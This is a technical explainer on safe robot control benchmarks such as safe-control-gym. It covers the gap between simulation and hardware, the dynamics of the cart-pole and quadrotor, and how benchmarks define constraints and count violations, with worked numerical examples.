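# Safe robot control benchmarks and the gap between simulation and hardware

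## What it means to control a robot safely, in simulation and on hardware

A safe robot control benchmark is a simulated task that a controller must perform well without breaking stated limits. The task might be balancing a pole on a cart, flying a quadrotor (a small drone with four propellers) or driving in traffic. The limits might be a maximum tilt, a wall or a minimum distance to the next car. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare methods from control engineering, which has kept aircraft and factories stable for decades, and reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Because the benchmarks run in software, a score alone doesn't show whether the same controller would behave as well on a real machine.

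### A quadrotor under a ceiling

A quadrotor that moves only up and down is about the simplest example that has every part of a safe control problem. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), an open-source benchmark suite, includes one. Suppose the quadrotor weighs 30 grams and its task is to hover one metre above the floor, under a ceiling 1.5 metres high.

Engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is a physical machine or a simulated one. Its state is the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment, here height and vertical speed. The input is the command that the controller sends to it, here the total thrust T of the motors. One equation connects them:

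acceleration = T/m − g

where m is the mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For 30 grams, a thrust of about 0.29 newtons holds the quadrotor still. An error in that number builds up twice, first into speed and then into height, so no fixed thrust will keep the quadrotor at one metre for long.

It needs feedback. A sensor measures the height, a rule called the policy turns the reading into a thrust, the motors apply it, the quadrotor moves, and the sensor measures again. One trip around this loop is a control step. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the loop for step k as

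xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ)

uₖ = π(yₖ, rₖ)

The function f gives the plant's next state from its current state x, the input u and a disturbance w, such as a draught. The function h models the sensor, which turns the state into a reading y with some noise v. The policy π computes the input from the reading and the reference r, the height wanted at that step. The reference stays at one metre for hovering, but for a task such as rising and sinking in a smooth wave, it changes at every step and traces out a reference path.

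An episode is one run from start to finish. At 100 control steps per second, a ten-second flight is an episode of 1,000 steps. The ceiling is a constraint on the state, and the motors' maximum thrust is a constraint on the input.

### Writing down a model, or learning from reward

A control engineer starts from the equation, including the mass and gravity, and works out a thrust rule that brings the quadrotor back to one metre after a gust. The engineer can often prove that the rule will work, and a standard tool for the proof is a Lyapunov function. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains this function as a measure of distance or energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises from one step to the next under the policy. There is no general recipe for constructing such a function, and doing so takes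 skill.

The engineer can also have a computer choose the thrusts in flight, using model predictive control (MPC). At every control step, the computer uses the model to find a short sequence of thrusts that keeps the quadrotor near its reference and below the ceiling. It applies only the first thrust, then plans again from the next reading.

All of this depends on the model. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a survey covering both fields, gives the typical assumptions. Either the model is right except for some unknown parameters, or the unknown part of the motion and the noise stay within a known bound. Suppose the model puts the quadrotor's mass at 33 grams when it is really 30. The thrust calculated to hold it still is then 10 percent too strong and accelerates it upward at about one metre per second squared. Without correction, it hits the ceiling after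 one second. Feedback corrects much of this error, because the next reading shows the climb. But if the planned path passes just under the ceiling, the real quadrotor can still hit it. Engineers can guard against this by planning for the worst case within the bound, though Brunke and colleagues note that this usually reduces performance.

An RL researcher does not need to write down the equation. The researcher chooses a reward, a number that is high when the quadrotor is near one metre and low when it touches the ceiling, and an algorithm searches for the policy that collects the most reward. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) describes the usual procedure, in which the algorithm picks a policy, runs it for an episode on a simulator or a physical system, records the states and rewards, and uses all the data recorded so far to pick a better policy. Its efficiency is measured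 by the total number of steps used, which is mL for m episodes of L steps each.

RL makes assumptions too, mainly that the robot can go through many trials, including failures, without serious harm. Early policies act more or less at random, and even later the algorithm has to try inputs that look worse than its current best to find out whether they are better. Some of those inputs will be unsafe. If a penalty is the only information about the ceiling, the quadrotor has to hit the ceiling before the algorithm can learn anything from the penalty. RL also assumes that the reward matches what the researcher wants. If the penalty is small enough, the best policy may bump the ceiling now and then.

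Many methods fall between classical control and reinforcement learning (RL). Learning-based control starts from the engineer's equation and corrects it with flight data, and some RL methods learn a model of the plant as they go. The starting points still matter in any comparison, because a method that begins with a nearly correct equation already has information that a method beginning with random thrusts must learn from flight data.

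### Why robots practise in simulators

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, point out that real systems are usually slow, fragile or expensive to run, and that there is often only one copy of the system to learn on. Exploratory actions on such a system usually have consequences. A simulator removes most of these problems. It can run faster than real time, in thousands of copies at once, and a crash only requires a reset. It also gives every competing controller the same conditions, which is hard to do in a laboratory, where batteries drain and air moves. Yuan and colleagues accept that real-robot experiments matter eventually, but chose simulation to lower the barrier to entry for researchers.

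This option is not always available. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes industrial settings where a good simulator rarely exists, so all exploration has to happen on the real system and training must take safety into account. Good simulators do exist for small quadrotors, whose physics is fairly well understood. Researchers usually train a policy before flying the drone, but in *Crazyflow*, Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026) trained a recovery policy in simulation while the real drone was already in the air.

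### The simulation-to-hardware gap

The simulation-to-hardware gap is the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and how it behaves on the real machine. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, keep this difference in behaviour apart from its cause. They use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulated and the real environment, and "performance gap" for what the mismatch does to a particular policy π:

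performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the total reward the policy can expect in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. The mismatch never vanishes, since no simulator is perfect, but the performance gap can still be small if the policy copes with the differences.

This formula gives too little weight to safety violations. If a policy hovers one centimetre under the ceiling in simulation but brushes against it on hardware, its reward may change very little, even though it has gone from no violations to one. Schuck and colleagues measure the gap more directly, as the root-mean-square distance between the simulated and real flight paths under the same controller. But this measure treats a centimetre too high the same as a centimetre too low, although only the first error causes a collision with the ceiling. Testing whether safety carries over to hardware therefore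 requires comparing the violations themselves.

Wrong parameters are one source of the mismatch between simulation and hardware. The simulated mass, drag or motor strength differs from the real one because someone measured it badly or because it changed afterwards, as parts wore or motors warmed up.

Simulators also leave out some physics. The one-line equation above omits both air and the battery. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators rarely model batteries because the voltage depends on the load, the temperature, and the battery's age and history. When the voltage drops, so does the maximum force the motors can produce, which matters most when a controller is already near that limit. Turbulence is even harder to model because small initial differences grow into large ones. For their quadrotor simulator, Schuck and colleagues model how the motors respond to commands, how rotor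 speed turns into thrust, further aerodynamic effects, and the onboard low-level controller. They fit the parameters to data from real flights.

Delay accumulates across the control loop, from sensing, state estimation and running the policy to communication and the motors, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). A quadrotor climbing at one metre per second rises five centimetres in 50 milliseconds, so a controller with that much delay acts on a height that is five centimetres out of date. Many simulators omit the motor delay and apply the commanded force immediately. Real radio links also lose messages, which simulated links almost never do.

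Sensor error is the remaining source of the gap between simulation and hardware. In simulation the policy can often read the exact state, while on hardware it has to rely on an estimate made from noisy and late measurements. If the height estimate is three centimetres too low, a quadrotor flies three centimetres higher than intended, however good the policy is. Simulators that add noise often use independent random errors of a fixed size. Real sensor errors depend on the motion and the surroundings, and they tend to persist from one reading to the next, so averaging removes less of the error than it does in simulation.

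Two complications make the gap between simulation and hardware more than a sum of modelling errors. First, policies can do very well in simulation by exploiting those errors, as Aljalbout and colleagues warn. For example, a policy trained where motors respond instantly may switch between full and zero thrust at every step, which scores well in the simulator but does not work on a real motor. Second, laboratories add protective measures to their robots, such as virtual walls or an automatic stop after lost messages, but seldom add them to the simulator. These measures then change the robot's behaviour in ways that were absent from training.

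### Three things "safe" can mean

Suppose a paper reports that its controller keeps the quadrotor below the ceiling. That can mean at least three different things.

Safe control can mean that a quadrotor never touches the ceiling while it is learning. Brunke and colleagues want safety guarantees to cover learning as well as the finished policy, partly to avoid costly hardware failures. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes the purpose of Safety Gym, an early RL benchmark with constraints, as testing whether a program can learn the best policy for a task without sacrificing safety during training. When all of the learning happens in a simulator, though, violations during training harm nobody, so counting them is useful mainly as preparation for learning on a real machine.

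A safety claim can instead be about the finished policy. A quadrotor may crash ten thousand times in simulation during training, as long as it no longer crashes afterward. This is the natural requirement when training ends before the real robot flies. Safe learning does not guarantee a safe finished policy. A safety filter, which changes a control input as little as possible to keep the plant within its constraints, can prevent every violation during training while the policy still outputs unsafe thrusts, so the quadrotor may crash once the filter is removed.

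Or the claim can be that the quadrotor stays below the ceiling when conditions change, for instance with a camera attached, a worn propeller or an open window. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw this distinction for controllers that manage diabetes. They write that researchers typically evaluate safe RL under fixed training conditions, and that whether the safety carries over to patients unlike those in training is a separate question. For robots, moving from the simulator to hardware usually changes several conditions at once. A benchmark that tests only the training conditions therefore provides little evidence about the real robot's safety, however few violations it records.

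The standard definitions do not settle which meaning applies. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe RL as respecting constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a researcher can choose either phase or both. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) requires safety during both training and deployment. Neither definition mentions changed conditions, though "deployment" could be read to include them.

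### Why the two fields had no common test

In 2018 Recht described the RL and control communities as "practically disjoint", although both study how to steer a system toward a goal. Vernade and colleagues attribute the split to the settings each field works in. RL developed within computer science, using simulators that allow millions of trials and often have no safety constraints. An RL method succeeds by scoring high on a standard benchmark or solving a task too complex for classical methods. Control research developed around physical machines, where stability and safety come first and optimal performance is often secondary. A control paper typically needs a mathematical guarantee to count as a contribution.

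Benchmark scores and proofs cannot replace each other as evidence of safety. A score covers only the situations someone simulated, while a proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, which Brunke and colleagues concede are difficult to check before the robot operates. A shared test would at least hold both kinds of controller to the same safety limit.

According to their survey, no such test existed as of 2021. Researchers who improved models from data mostly tried their methods on abstract numerical examples, while those who encouraged safety in RL mostly used physics simulators and grid worlds (small boards on which a program moves from square to square). Only a minority of the work came with open code, and even with the code, RL results could depend on careful tuning. Many RL environments resembled no existing robot, and they often had no randomness or variation in the surroundings.

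Software was also part of the problem. RL researchers had a common interface in OpenAI's Gym, in which a program sends an input and receives an observation and a reward. Trial-and-error methods need only that, but an MPC controller also needs the equation of motion and the constraints, which Gym has no standard way to provide. Some RL environments had already added constraints or disturbances, but Brunke and colleagues found none with a single interface for both RL and control that also supplied the available prior knowledge of the plant.

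They set out four requirements for a shared benchmark built on simulated physics:

- it should be simple enough that people adopt it;
- it should be realistic enough to represent meaningful robots;
- it should have intuitive interfaces for both control and RL researchers;
- it should provide useful measures for comparison, such as how much data each method needs.

The first two requirements conflict. Each effect from the previous pages that a designer adds, whether battery, delay or turbulence, makes the simulator more faithful but the benchmark harder to adopt and interpret. None of the four requirements includes flying the winning controller on a real robot. Brunke and colleagues say that ideally all research would move from a closely matched simulation to real robots whenever possible, and they present the benchmark as a step toward that. They tried to meet the four requirements with safe-control-gym,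 which Yuan and colleagues, largely the same group, describe in full.

In 2026 Schoellig, who co-wrote both the survey and safe-control-gym, argued with other colleagues that the field still needs benchmarks that reflect the requirements of deployment. They want these benchmarks to compare required prior knowledge, computing time, robustness, safety and generalization, as well as performance and the amount of data.

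## The simulated cart-pole and quadrotor, and the model each controller is given

safe-control-gym has three plants: a pole balanced on a cart, a quadrotor that can only rise and sink, and a quadrotor that can also tilt and move sideways. Yuan and colleagues follow an old piece of advice from control engineering, that a benchmark problem should be complex enough to expose a controller's weaknesses and simple enough for people to understand the comparison. Researchers still use these plants. *Fuz-RL* (2026), which proposes a method for safe RL under uncertainty, takes the cart-pole and the tilting quadrotor as its base environments.

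The benchmark's main addition is that each plant comes with its equations of motion in a form that a controller can read and use.

### The cart-pole

The cart-pole is an upright pole hinged to a cart that runs along a straight track. The controller can push the cart left or right but cannot push the pole directly. Control engineers and RL researchers have used this system since the 1980s.

The state has four numbers: the cart's position x and speed ẋ, and the pole's angle from vertical θ and its rate of turning θ̇. (One dot means a rate of change and two dots mean an acceleration.) The input is the force F on the cart. If M is the mass of cart and pole together, mₚ the mass of the pole and 2l its length, then without friction

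θ̈ = [g sin θ − cos θ (F + mₚ l θ̇² sin θ)/M] / [l (4/3 − mₚ cos² θ/M)]

ẍ = [F + mₚ l (θ̇² sin θ − θ̈ cos θ)] / M

In the first equation, g sin θ is gravity pulling a leaning pole further over. F has a minus sign, so pushing the cart to the right tips the pole to the left.

The cart-pole is unstable, so a small error grows unless the controller corrects it. For a one-metre pole much lighter than the cart, the equations imply that once the pole is falling, its tilt doubles about every 0.18 seconds. A controller that acts 50 times per second has nine steps in that time.

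The cart-pole is also non-minimum phase, meaning that forcing one quantity to follow its target perfectly makes another part of the system unstable. Here, the controlled quantity is the cart's position. If a controller held the cart perfectly still, the equations would reduce for small tilts to (4/3) l θ̈ = g θ, and the pole would fall.

To travel a metre to the right, the cart first has to move left, which tips the pole to the right, and then accelerate to the right under the leaning pole. At a lean of five degrees, an acceleration of about 0.86 metres per second squared keeps the lean from growing. If the cart is at rest at the left end of its permitted track with the pole upright, it can't move right without first crossing that safety limit, so a controller has to leave some room well before the cart gets there.

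### The vertical quadrotor, in numbers

The vertical quadrotor is the plant from the ceiling example, and its height z follows z̈ = T/m − g. It is the only linear plant of the three, meaning that doubling the extra thrust doubles the extra acceleration, whatever the quadrotor's height or speed.

*MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (Tayal, 2026), a newer drone simulator, lists the physical parameters of the Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor common in research. The Crazyflie weighs 27 grams, and its motors can produce 2.25 times its weight in thrust. Hovering therefore takes 0.027 × 9.8 ≈ 0.265 newtons of thrust, or 0.066 newtons per motor, and the maximum total thrust is about 0.60 newtons.

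Suppose the controller acts 50 times per second, so that one control step lasts 0.02 seconds. Ten percent more thrust than hover accelerates the quadrotor upward at 0.98 metres per second squared, and ten percent less accelerates it downward at the same rate. Starting from rest, four control steps might go like this:

| Control step | Thrust | Speed afterwards | Height above start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
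| 1 | 0.291 N | 2 cm/s up | 0.2 mm |
| 2 | 0.238 N | 0 | 0.4 mm |
| 3 | 0.238 N | 2 cm/s down | 0.2 mm |
| 4 | 0.291 N | 0 | 0 |

One step of thrust above hover followed by one step below brings the quadrotor to rest 0.4 millimetres too high, and getting back takes another step below and another above. A controller that used only the height, pushing down when the quadrotor was too high and up when it was too low, would repeatedly overshoot its target, so the controller must also use the speed.

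Yuan and colleagues call the quadrotor unstable too, though in a milder sense than the cart-pole. Nothing pushes it away from its target height or brings it back, so any leftover speed carries it further away.

### The planar quadrotor

The planar (2D) quadrotor moves in a vertical plane. Its state has six numbers: horizontal position x, height z, pitch angle θ and the rate of change of each. It has two inputs, T₁ and T₂, each the combined thrust of one pair of motors on either side of the body:

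ẍ = sin θ (T₁ + T₂)/m

z̈ = cos θ (T₁ + T₂)/m − g

θ̈ = (T₂ − T₁) d/I

I is the moment of inertia, which measures how strongly the body resists turning. The distance d is the arm length divided by √2.

Tilting the quadrotor redirects its thrust, and the sines and cosines of the tilt angle make the plant nonlinear. At hover thrust and a tilt of 10 degrees, the quadrotor accelerates sideways at 1.7 metres per second squared and downward at 0.15. At 30 degrees, the sideways acceleration is 4.9, about three times as much, but the downward acceleration is 1.3, nearly nine times as much. A controller that treats the plant as linear around hover predicts no downward acceleration, which is nearly right only for gentle movements.

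The quadrotor can move in three ways in the plane (sideways, vertically and by turning) but has only two inputs, so the controller cannot command a sideways force directly. It has to make the thrusts unequal so that the body tilts, and the tilt then gradually builds up sideways speed. The body tilts quickly. With Tayal's figures for the Crazyflie (an arm of 39.7 millimetres and a moment of inertia of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ kilogram metres squared), a difference between T₁ and T₂ of one percent of the hover thrust tips a level quadrotor by more than nine degrees in a quarter of a second.

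### Two tasks and one cost

Each plant has two tasks. In stabilization, the controller brings the plant to a fixed state and keeps it there, for example holding the quadrotor in a hover at one metre. In trajectory tracking, the target moves along a circle, a sine wave, a figure eight or a square, with a new reference for every control step.

RL researchers have traditionally scored the cart-pole with a fixed reward for each step in which the pole stays up, ending the episode when it tilts too far. With this reward a pole that leans and drifts earns as much as one that stands perfectly still. Control engineers usually minimize a quadratic cost instead, and safe-control-gym offers this too:

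J = ½ Σᵢ [(xᵢ − xᵢʳᵉᶠ)ᵀ Q (xᵢ − xᵢʳᵉᶠ) + (uᵢ − uᵢʳᵉᶠ)ᵀ R (uᵢ − uᵢʳᵉᶠ)]

Here xᵢ is the whole state at step i and uᵢ is the input. Q and R are usually lists of weights, in which case the formula squares each error, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results. For hovering, the reference input is the hover thrust, so the input adds to the cost only when it differs from that thrust. An RL algorithm can use the negative of this cost as its reward, so that both kinds of controller optimize the same objective.

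The weights determine how much each error matters in judging the flight. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025), which uses the planar quadrotor, gives a weight of 5 to each position error, 0.1 to each speed error and to the pitch angle, 0.001 to the pitch rate and 0.1 to each thrust. In the formula above, being 10 centimetres off to one side then adds as much to the cost as flying 0.7 metres per second too fast. Thrust has little effect on the cost, since cutting both pairs of motors on that study's 33-gram quadrotor would add only about a tenth as much to the cost of that step as the 10-centimetre error.

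The cost treats errors above and below the target alike, so the ceiling has to come in as a separate constraint.

For tracking tasks, the benchmark also adds the target position to the RL policy's observation, because the best thrust depends on where the target is. Without it, two moments with the same state could require different control inputs, but the policy would receive the same observation at both.

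### What runs the plant and what the controller receives

PyBullet, an open-source physics engine, simulates the robot's motion. CasADi, an optimization toolkit, expresses the same robot's equations of motion as formulas that another program can manipulate.

The standard Gym interface has two main commands, `reset` and `step`. `reset` starts an episode. In safe-control-gym it also returns a dictionary called `reset_info`, which contains:

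- the equations of motion, the quadratic cost and any constraints, all as CasADi formulas;
- the initial state;
- the reference states and inputs for the task.

The controller then chooses an input and passes it to `step`. With control at 50 hertz (steps per second) and physics at 1000 hertz, PyBullet advances the plant by 20 steps of one millisecond each. `step` returns the new observation, the reward, a flag showing whether the episode has ended, and an `info` dictionary, which in this benchmark reports where the plant stands relative to each constraint. The current code uses Gymnasium, Gym's successor, whose standard interface splits that flag in two. One flag marks episodes that ended because of what happened in them, such as a crash, and the other marks episodes that were cut off, usually by a time limit.

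A model-free RL algorithm learns without equations, so it can ignore `reset_info` and treat the benchmark like any other Gym environment. An MPC controller plans with the equations in `reset_info`. CasADi can differentiate these equations exactly, which makes them more useful for planning than a simulator that only outputs numbers. The controller uses the derivatives to calculate how a slightly different thrust now would change the height and tilt later. Simpler controllers use the same derivatives to get the linear approximation they need.

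The formulas do not include the disturbances that the benchmark can add, and a researcher can give the simulated plant a different mass from the one in the equations. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, who work with a safe-control-gym quadrotor and a real Crazyflie, write this split as

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) = f̄(xₖ, uₖ) + w(xₖ, uₖ)

The plant follows f. The safety filter knows only the prior model f̄ and a set that is certain to contain the error w.

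If the prior model of the 27-gram vertical quadrotor uses a mass of 33 grams, it predicts that the quadrotor sinks at a thrust of 0.265 newtons, when the real plant hovers. After one control step at that thrust, the predicted speed is off by about 3.6 centimetres per second. The error grows with thrust, reaching about 8 centimetres per second at full thrust. To be sure of covering the error, the filter has to allow for the larger figure even though the quadrotor spends most of its time near hover, and planning for the worst case in this way reduces performance.

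A model that gives the mass of a 27-gram quadrotor as 33 grams can still have the right form of equation. A controller that can estimate the mass from flight data then has almost everything it needs. This is usually the case in safe-control-gym, because PyBullet simulates much the same rigid bodies that the equations describe.

### What the plants leave out

The equations for all three plants omit friction, air drag, the battery and motor delay. According to Tayal, motor lag and delays in carrying out commands are usually the biggest unmodelled effects on small quadrotors.

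Schuck and colleagues measured how much drag matters in gym-pybullet-drones, another quadrotor simulator built on PyBullet. They flew a real Crazyflie around a circle and simulated the same flight. At nine seconds per lap, the simulated and real paths differed by 47 millimetres (root-mean-square) without drag, 32 with the simulator's optional drag model, and 14 with drag coefficients identified from their own flights. At 3.5 seconds per lap, the differences were 122, 83 and 41 millimetres. Modelling drag therefore removed well over half of the mismatch, but only when the coefficients had been measured on that drone.

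The original benchmark also leaves out the third dimension. A real quadrotor can fly in a plane if its four motors balance each other in the remaining directions, but the planar plant has no sideways roll and no yaw (turning about the vertical axis). It therefore cannot reproduce some problems, such as the yaw disturbance that occurs when a rotor speeds up and twists the body in the opposite direction. Schuck and colleagues tried a fast circle in two simulators that omit this effect, Flightmare and Learning to Fly. The simulated drone crashed after 2.2 seconds in one and 13.8 seconds in the other, while the real one completed the flight.

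Since the original paper, Yuan and colleagues have added a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions, with an example in which it follows a figure eight, and support for acados, a faster solver for MPC. Version 1.0.0 came out in October 2024. A separate version for a competition adds the firmware of the real Crazyflie, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, so a controller can work through the same onboard program in simulation as on the drone.

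The same laboratory has since published more detailed formulas outside the benchmark. utiasDSL's documentation page *Symbolic Models (CasADi)* describes a state of 17 numbers: three for position, four for orientation, three each for velocity and turning rate, and four for rotor speeds. Including the rotor speeds lets a controller plan for motor lag instead of assuming that thrust changes instantly.

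### How fast the simulation runs

Yuan and colleagues report that a single simulation on a laptop, with physics at 1000 hertz, runs at 10 to 20 times real time. Their detailed figures span a slightly wider range, from about 25 times real time for the cart-pole to 9 for the planar quadrotor, falling to 22 and 8 with constraints and disturbances switched on. With the graphics window open, both run slightly slower than real time, though those runs used coarser physics.

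At these speeds, a million control steps with the quadrotor take about 36 minutes, which is tolerable for one training run but slow for the hundreds that careful tuning can require.

The short physics steps account for part of the computing time. An older PyBullet pendulum environment runs at 158 times real time, but it takes only 60 physics steps per simulated second. It therefore completes about 9,500 physics steps per second of computing time, compared with nearly 25,000 for the cart-pole.

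Graphics processors (GPUs) can run thousands of copies of a simulation at once. Tayal notes that safe-control-gym has no proper interface for this. The GPU version of MuJoCo-Drones-Gym runs 4,096 copies by default. Schuck and colleagues found their simulator, Crazyflow, about 100 times faster than gym-pybullet-drones when both ran the same number of parallel simulations. Crazyflow peaks at about 900 million steps per second when it simulates millions of drones on a consumer GPU. The planar quadrotor in safe-control-gym runs at about 9,000 physics steps per second, but that is for one drone on a laptop, so the nearly 100,000-fold difference partly reflects the number of drones and the hardware.

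According to *UWB Meets Crazyflow* (2026), Crazyflow is fast partly because it covers only free flight, so it can skip the solver that general physics engines use to compute contacts. It can still check for collisions, and a ceiling is easy to express as a height limit. Crazyflow simulates only drones, so the cart-pole needs another simulator.

Crazyflow also supplies CasADi versions of its models, as safe-control-gym does. At this speed, though, a controller can use the simulator itself as its prior model. Schuck and colleagues built a form of MPC that simulates 500,000 candidate input sequences of 25 steps each, 50 times per second, and favours the best. That comes to 625 million simulated steps per second, with no simplified equations. If the benchmark's plant is the same simulator, such a controller has a perfect prior model, and the researcher must add any errors deliberately.

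## How benchmarks write constraints and count violations

A limit such as a ceiling needs its own rule, separate from the quadratic cost. Control engineers usually require the limit to hold at every step, while most safe RL researchers cap the average amount of violation per episode. Flights that briefly exceed the ceiling would fail the every-step requirement but could still stay under the average cap. The Real-World RL suite checks a list of yes-or-no limits and counts how often the robot breaks each one.

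### A limit at every control step

safe-control-gym follows the control convention. A constraint is a function c of the state and input, and the controller has to keep

cʲ(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0

for every constraint j and every control step i. For a ceiling at 1.5 metres, c is simply z − 1.5. Yuan and colleagues supply default limits and let researchers add their own, on the state, the input or both, in three forms. For the quadrotors these might be:

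- bounded: −20° ≤ θ ≤ 20°, which limits the tilt;
- linear: z + 0.5ż − 1.5 ≤ 0, which lowers the permitted height while the quadrotor climbs, to 1.3 metres at a speed of 0.4 metres per second;
- quadratic: x² + (z − 1)² − 0.25 ≤ 0, which keeps the planar quadrotor within half a metre of a point one metre above the floor.

When each step has its own limit, low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) makes this point about RL.

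The value of c also gives the size of the margin or the violation. At a height of 1.48 metres, c is −0.02, and at 1.53 metres it is +0.03, which means the quadrotor is three centimetres too high. However, when Yuan and colleagues compare controllers, they plot the fraction of time spent in violation, which doesn't show how large the violations were.

### A budget for the whole episode

Safe RL researchers mostly use the constrained Markov decision process. It is the standard RL setting, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the input and chance, with a second signal added to the reward. This signal is a constraint cost, usually 1 for a step that breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. (It has nothing to do with the quadratic cost, which measures tracking.) Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a suite of 16 simulated tasks for constrained RL, writes the problem as

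maximize J(π) = E[Σ r(xₜ, uₜ)] subject to H(π) = E[Σ c(xₜ, uₜ)] ≤ d

J is the expected total reward per episode, H is the expected total constraint cost, and d is the cost budget. E is the average over all episodes the policy might produce.

Gronauer sets the budget d at 25 in nine tasks, 10 in three and 0.2 in four. Episodes in the tasks with a budget of 25 last between 250 and 1,000 steps. If each violating step adds 1 to the total, that budget permits violations in 10 percent of the steps in the shortest episodes and 2.5 percent in the longest. Those 25 steps last half a second at a control rate of 50 hertz and a quarter of a second at 100 hertz.

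The ranking rule places any algorithm within budget above any algorithm over it, and ranks those within budget by reward. Cutting the cost from 24 to zero therefore doesn't improve an algorithm's rank. A limit of 25 remains common. In *CRAX*, a newer benchmark that runs on graphics processors, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25.

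### Yes-or-no limits in the Real-World RL suite

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built the Real-World RL suite by adding practical difficulties, such as delays and safety limits, to existing simulated tasks. They chose limits meant to stop a machine from harming itself. In the suite's cart-pole task the pole starts out hanging down, and the controller has to swing it up and balance it. The task has three limits:

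- `slider_pos`: the cart stays between two points on the track, x_l < x < x_r;
- `slider_accel`: the cart's acceleration stays below a maximum, ẍ < A_max;
- `balance_velocity`: either the pole is far from upright, |θ| > θ_L, or it turns slowly, θ̇ < θ̇_V.

The `balance_velocity` constraint limits the pole's speed only near the top. The pole needs speed to get there, but it will swing past upright if it arrives too fast. The suite's walking robots have similar limits on joint angles, joint speeds and the force on a foot.

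A single number, `safety_coeff`, sets how strict the limits are. The limits are easiest to satisfy at 1 and tighten as the coefficient falls toward 0. A violation count from this suite therefore means little without the coefficient used.

In their main test of these limits, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues train a policy that ignores them and record how often it breaks each one. The separate counts help with diagnosis. On the cart-pole, the violations cluster while the cart swings back and forth, which a total for the episode would not show.

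They also try giving the policy a reason to care, through a mixed reward:

reward = (1 − α) × task reward + α × number of limits satisfied at that step

Breaking one limit for one step lowers the combined reward by α, so α/(1 − α) of extra task reward makes up for it. That is 0.25 units at α = 0.2 and 4 units at α = 0.8. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues raised α, the policies quickly began to respect the limits, but too high a value quickly ruined performance on the task. This is unsurprising given the formula, because a pole hanging motionless under a cart parked mid-track satisfies all three limits at every step.

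Ray, Achiam and Amodei object to fixed mixtures of this kind in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym. A designer who will accept one violating step per episode can set the budget d to 1, but cannot work out the matching penalty weight α before training. If the penalty is too small, the policy learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing. They add that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which fewer violations make the system no safer in any useful sense. A designer can set the budget at that point, whereas a weighted sum keeps rewarding further reductions in violations.

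### Ten flights, counted several ways

Suppose a quadrotor flies ten simulated episodes of 500 steps, ten seconds each at 50 hertz. Nine have no violations. In the tenth, it spends 200 steps above the ceiling limit, which the simulator lets it fly through. If each violating step has a cost of 1, the mean cost per episode is 200/10 = 20, so the policy meets a budget of 25. But it fails a rule that requires every step to satisfy the constraint, because it violates the limit in 200 of 5,000 steps, or 4 percent of the time.

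Two other policies show how much each count leaves out. In every episode, policy B spends 20 steps above the limit and policy C spends one.

| | Policy A (one bad episode) | Policy B (20 steps each time) | Policy C (one step each time) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean cost per episode | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Budget of 25 | met | met | met |
| Steps in violation | 4% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Episodes with a violation | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
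| Cost of the worst episode | 200 | 20 | 1 |
| Every-step rule | fails | fails | fails |

Mean cost and the percentage of steps in violation do not distinguish A from B, because both metrics divide the same total by a different number. All three policies fail the every-step rule. C is by far the safest by mean cost, but if the ceiling were concrete and any contact wrecked the quadrotor, C would wreck one on each of its ten flights, while A would wreck only one in total.

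Trained policies can behave like Policy A. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes alongside the overall mean. On a box-pushing task with a budget of 25, policies trained with the paper's own method had a mean cost of 20, but their worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. Tetteh and Fleming also tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, where the worst tenth cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The mean was also over budget in all but one of those results, so the usual measure would already have flagged most of them. *SteinGate* (2026) explains that a limit on expected cost lets a policy offset rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs.

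The worst-tenth average is also incomplete, because it rates B and C as safe. Readers need both this average, which measures how badly violations pile up within an episode, and the share of episodes with any violation, which measures how often violations occur at all.

The table doesn't show how far above the limit the quadrotor went. Two hundred steps at one millimetre above it would produce the same entries as two hundred steps at thirty centimetres. A cost that grows with the size of the violation would distinguish these cases. Tomilin and colleagues use one for some of their limits, including a maximum height, but their costs for speeding and for leaving the permitted area are 0 or 1. Summing a graded cost creates a different ambiguity, because a hundred steps at one centimetre add up to the same total as one step at a metre. Reporting the largest violation alongside the total would easily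 resolve this.

### Hard, soft and chance constraints

Brunke and colleagues sort constraints by the strength of the guarantee. A hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every step. A chance constraint requires c ≤ 0 with at least a given probability p. A soft constraint only encourages the controller to respect the limit. In the usual version, the controller may exceed the limit by up to ε (c ≤ ε), but incurs a penalty that is zero only when ε is zero. They also place the cost budget at this weakest level because it restricts only the expected total.

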